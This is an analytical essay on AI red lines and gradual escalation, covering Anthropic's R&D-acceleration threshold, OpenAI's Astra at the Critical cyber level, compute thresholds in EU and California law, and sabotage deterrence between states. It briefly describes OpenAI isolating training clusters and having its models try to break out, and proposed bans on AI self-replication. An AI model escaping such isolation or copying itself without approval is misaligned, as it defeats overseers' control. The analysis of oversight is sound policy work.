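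Five days later Anthropic agreed, with a qualification. In an amended prospectus for its planned public share sale, dated 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. The previous version, dated 2 November, had warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The day before the amendment, Anthropic had published a safety document judging that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

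On one reading the threshold worked as written. The policy allows Anthropic to act on expectations before the evidence is complete, and Anthropic did so against its own commercial interest, nine days before its shares were due to start trading. But it isn't clear what the determination obliges Anthropic to do. Outside review becomes compulsory when a risk report has significant redactions and covers a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one it concludes has crossed the threshold. In November the company had met the threshold, though none of its released models had. The promise to delay also covers models that Anthropic will develop "imminently", but it requires clear evidence that competitors are far behind. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

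The policy's plans for this stage include ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether models behave as intended, and records of all critical AI-development work, which AI would search for threats. These measures are useful, but none of them requires Anthropic to slow down.

### Astra at the Critical level

OpenAI announced its current framework in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the High threshold for cyber abilities vague and the Critical threshold extremely high. OpenAI's models reached the Critical threshold less than 17 months after the announcement.

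OpenAI's models advanced gradually towards the threshold, and the company could foresee them reaching it. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that the models' score on one hacking exercise had risen from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 76 per cent in November. OpenAI began to plan as though each new model could reach the High level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber abilities in a coming model, Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra met the threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

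OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra two days later, with restrictions. The framework allowed the release of a model at the "Critical" level if it had sufficient safeguards, and OpenAI strengthened them before the release. The red line held in the sense that crossing it had consequences, though anyone who took "Critical" to mean a level that no released model would reach could fairly say that it had failed. OpenAI also judged for itself whether the safeguards were good enough, even though it wanted to release the model.

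Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework as its models approached the limits it set. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's wider changes to the Hugging Face incident, the evidence about Astra and rapid progress in its own research. These are reasons to make the rules stricter, but a company also has most to gain from looser rules in these circumstances. Outsiders therefore need to compare the old and new frameworks, not just read the announcements.

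By November, OpenAI was responding more strongly than the framework had required in September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company paused internal training and held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Each model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before outside release.

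The same post describes a red line for agents, OpenAI's decision to train its frontier models with no live internet access. Schelling favored all-or-none limits of this kind, and with this one nobody has to argue about whether one more connection matters. OpenAI backs it with denial, isolating the machines and cutting the whole cluster off from the internet. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out. The line can't apply in ordinary use, where many of the models need the internet to be useful. So far the only evidence that the line holds comes from OpenAI.

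### Adding up modifications

Companies can rewrite their own policies in a week. Laws change more slowly, but companies can get around them in small steps too, depending on what regulators count.

Training compute is easier to count than ability, which is why lawmakers use it. It is an incomplete proxy, because developers keep finding ways to do more with less. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, a developer can match today's 10²⁵ FLOP model in two years with about 1.1 × 10²⁴. A threshold that never moves therefore lets through more capable models every year. (It also catches more models, because companies are training larger ones.)

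Thresholds are also difficult to apply when one company modifies another's model. The EU doesn't want every small business that adapts a model to take on the duties of its maker, so under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

Suppose the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third of which is 1 × 10²⁵. Three companies modify it in turn, each starting from the version the previous company released.

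| Company | Compute it adds (10²⁵ FLOP) | Added so far | Over a third on its own? | Over a third in total? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.9 | 0.9 | no | no |
| Second | 0.9 | 1.8 | no | yes |
| Third | 0.9 | 2.7 | no | yes |

Together, the modifications use 90 per cent as much compute as the original training, but no company becomes a provider if each is judged alone. Comparing each modification with the latest version instead of the original would be worse. The base would grow from 3 to 4 to 5.3 to 7.1, so three companies that each went up to the limit could together add more compute than the original training used.

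Whether the EU would add up the modifications depends on who makes them. If the original provider keeps training its model, everything it does belongs to the same model's lifecycle, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). Training in stages doesn't avoid the 10²⁵ presumption, because the AI Act counts cumulative training compute. The third-of-the-original test applies only to other companies, and the Commission words it for "the modification", in the singular. On that wording, the three companies in the example stay below the threshold. But the underlying question is whether the model has undergone a "significant change", which regulators judge case by case, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2025). A regulator could decide that the second company's version had changed significantly from the original, though it is uncertain whether one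 would.

Freshfields explains that a company that can't find out or estimate the original compute must use a fixed threshold, which for models with systemic risk is about 0.33 × 10²⁵ FLOP. All three companies in the example would exceed that, so the outcome would depend on whether the original developer had published its numbers. For now the gap is mostly theoretical, because a modification of 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP is nearly large enough to count as a systemic-risk model itself, and the Commission expects few modifications to reach the one-third threshold. The gap will matter more as computing gets cheaper. A company that crosses the threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

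California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. This total explicitly includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then fine-tunes it twice, using 0.6 × 10²⁵ each time, the second round brings the model under the law.

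California's threshold mostly determines who has to publish a safety framework and follow it. Large developers choose their own capability thresholds within that framework. OpenAI wrote a separate document for this purpose, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it describes as designed to meet baseline legal requirements. The state can punish a company for breaking its published rules, but not easily for writing lenient ones or loosening them a little each year.

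### Threatening sabotage

No regulator can enforce a threshold on a great power. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) propose that rival states do so by threatening sabotage. They fear that a state with superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, could dominate all the others or lose control of the AI. Its rivals would therefore have strong reason to sabotage any attempt to build it, and if every government expects this, none should try.

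*Superintelligence Strategy* calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The possible responses range from spying to covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centers. The paper recommends that states make these steps of escalation clear to one another, and that they build data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

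Critics, including the forecaster Peter Wildeford, object that AI development has no clear point at which to strike. Unlike a nuclear attack, which is conspicuous, a training run looks much like the previous one. If a rival waits for proof, the other side's lead may already be permanent. If it strikes early, it starts a conflict over what may have been ordinary commercial research.

METR's work on Anthropic strengthens this objection. METR spent 11 weeks on it, with access to internal data and staff, and its estimate of the acceleration still ranged from 1.5 to 2.8. A foreign intelligence service would have far worse information when deciding whether to attack. In Fearon's bargaining model, a defender facing steps this small never finds a good moment to fight, even though it can see where the steps lead.

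The proposal contains two replies. The first is that there is a distinctive stage, an "intelligence recursion" in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and improve faster than people can follow. States could agree in advance to treat this stage as the red line. The second is that an escalation ladder lets a state begin with minor sabotage, so it doesn't need to be certain before it acts. Later in 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended the idea against its critics in the essay *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

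The first reply is weaker than it looked in 2025, because recursive self-improvement may arrive gradually, with no single day that marks its start. At Anthropic, people still directed the research while their AI assistants roughly doubled its pace, and METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

The ladder is more promising, for the same reason that states prefer modest punishments to war over a reef. But covert sabotage is well suited to small, deniable steps. A sabotaged training run looks like bad luck, and the victim has to decide whether to start a fight over it. Years of sabotage slowed Iran's enrichment without stopping it, and Iran's program was far smaller than an AI industry on which whole economies depend. Both sides could end up using salami tactics against each other's laboratories and mistaking some accidents for attacks.

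### The Global Call

A treaty would be a less dangerous way to draw a line between states. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched on 22 September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates. Three nonprofits organized it: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. They wanted the lines to be clear and verifiable, with robust enforcement, but *Global call for AI red lines* notes that the letter did not specify them. That probably made it easier to sign, but it left governments to choose the lines, which is the hardest part.

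By December 2026, with only weeks left before the deadline, governments had reached no such agreement as far as is publicly known, so there is no international red line for AI to test. Missing the deadline wouldn't show that the idea is wrong, since arms-control treaties have usually taken longer than 15 months.

The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* shows how hard it will be to write a red line that holds against gradual advance. The statement comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists. It proposes, among other limits, that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. If AI does half the work of building its successor this year and nine-tenths the next, a person can still approve and assist at every stage. The rule forbids only the final step,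 when human approval or assistance ends. The statement's proposal on proof is stronger. Developers would have to demonstrate that they will not cross the red lines, so in doubtful cases the defender would not have to prove a violation.

### Do the remedies work?

A fixed baseline stops each step from becoming the standard for judging the next. If the pace of progress rises by half every year, it never doubles from one year to the next, but by the third year it is more than double the first year's pace (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25). Anthropic's research threshold uses a fixed baseline, the pace without significant help from AI. There is some evidence that this works, because Anthropic's gradual acceleration did eventually register. Its weakness is that Anthropic can redefine the baseline, and it revised the threshold's wording in April and July.

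Between its regular reports, Anthropic must analyze the risks of a newly released model if it is significantly more capable than every model whose risks the company has already analyzed in public. This moving baseline is sensible because several small increases without an analysis still add up. However, each published analysis resets the baseline, and a brief one would be enough.

Cumulative counting closes the gap in the example of the three companies, and California wrote it into law in one sentence. There is no evidence yet that it has changed what any developer does. It also works only for quantities that can be added together, such as FLOP. Nobody knows how to add a small gain in hacking skill to a small gain in persuasion.

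Responses decided in advance have a mixed record. They have lasted when companies could bear the burden. Anthropic has kept the protections against biological and chemical weapons that an earlier version of its policy required, and OpenAI added safeguards when Astra reached the Critical level. But Anthropic dropped its most demanding promise, to stop if it lacked adequate safeguards, before it had to keep it. Maass's model would predict this, since a defender responds only when it would lose less by responding than it can expect to save. A company can't easily bind itself to a response that could ruin it, so commitments that severe probably need someone else to enforce them.

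The best evidence is for outside verification. After reviewing Anthropic's February report, METR expected the company to revise the public version (METR 2026). In its review of the August report, METR published a different judgment from Anthropic's on whether the July models had crossed the line, and within a week Anthropic declared the threshold met. This doesn't prove that METR caused the declaration, because Anthropic had already warned investors that it was close.

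METR could assess Anthropic only because the company let it, and readers still can't check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The concern about helping other developers is valid and will apply to every future review of this kind. Verification may therefore depend on a few trusted people seeing everything, while the public sees mainly their conclusions.

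Companies have at least shown that they will carry out graded responses, and a threat of a short delay is much easier to believe than a threat to stop forever. OpenAI paused some training and held back a model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the six-week delay, which he considered substantial when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

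These delays were voluntary, and no published threshold set their length. If a developer knew that each crossing would bring only a six-week delay, it could treat the delay as a routine part of its schedule. Amodei has proposed a law that would require companies to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, give independent evaluators access like an employee's, and let regulators block training, internal use or commercial release if they found the risks unacceptable. Regulators would still have to decide how much risk to accept, one model at a time. But they would not be competing with the companies they judged, and they could apply the same delay to all of them.
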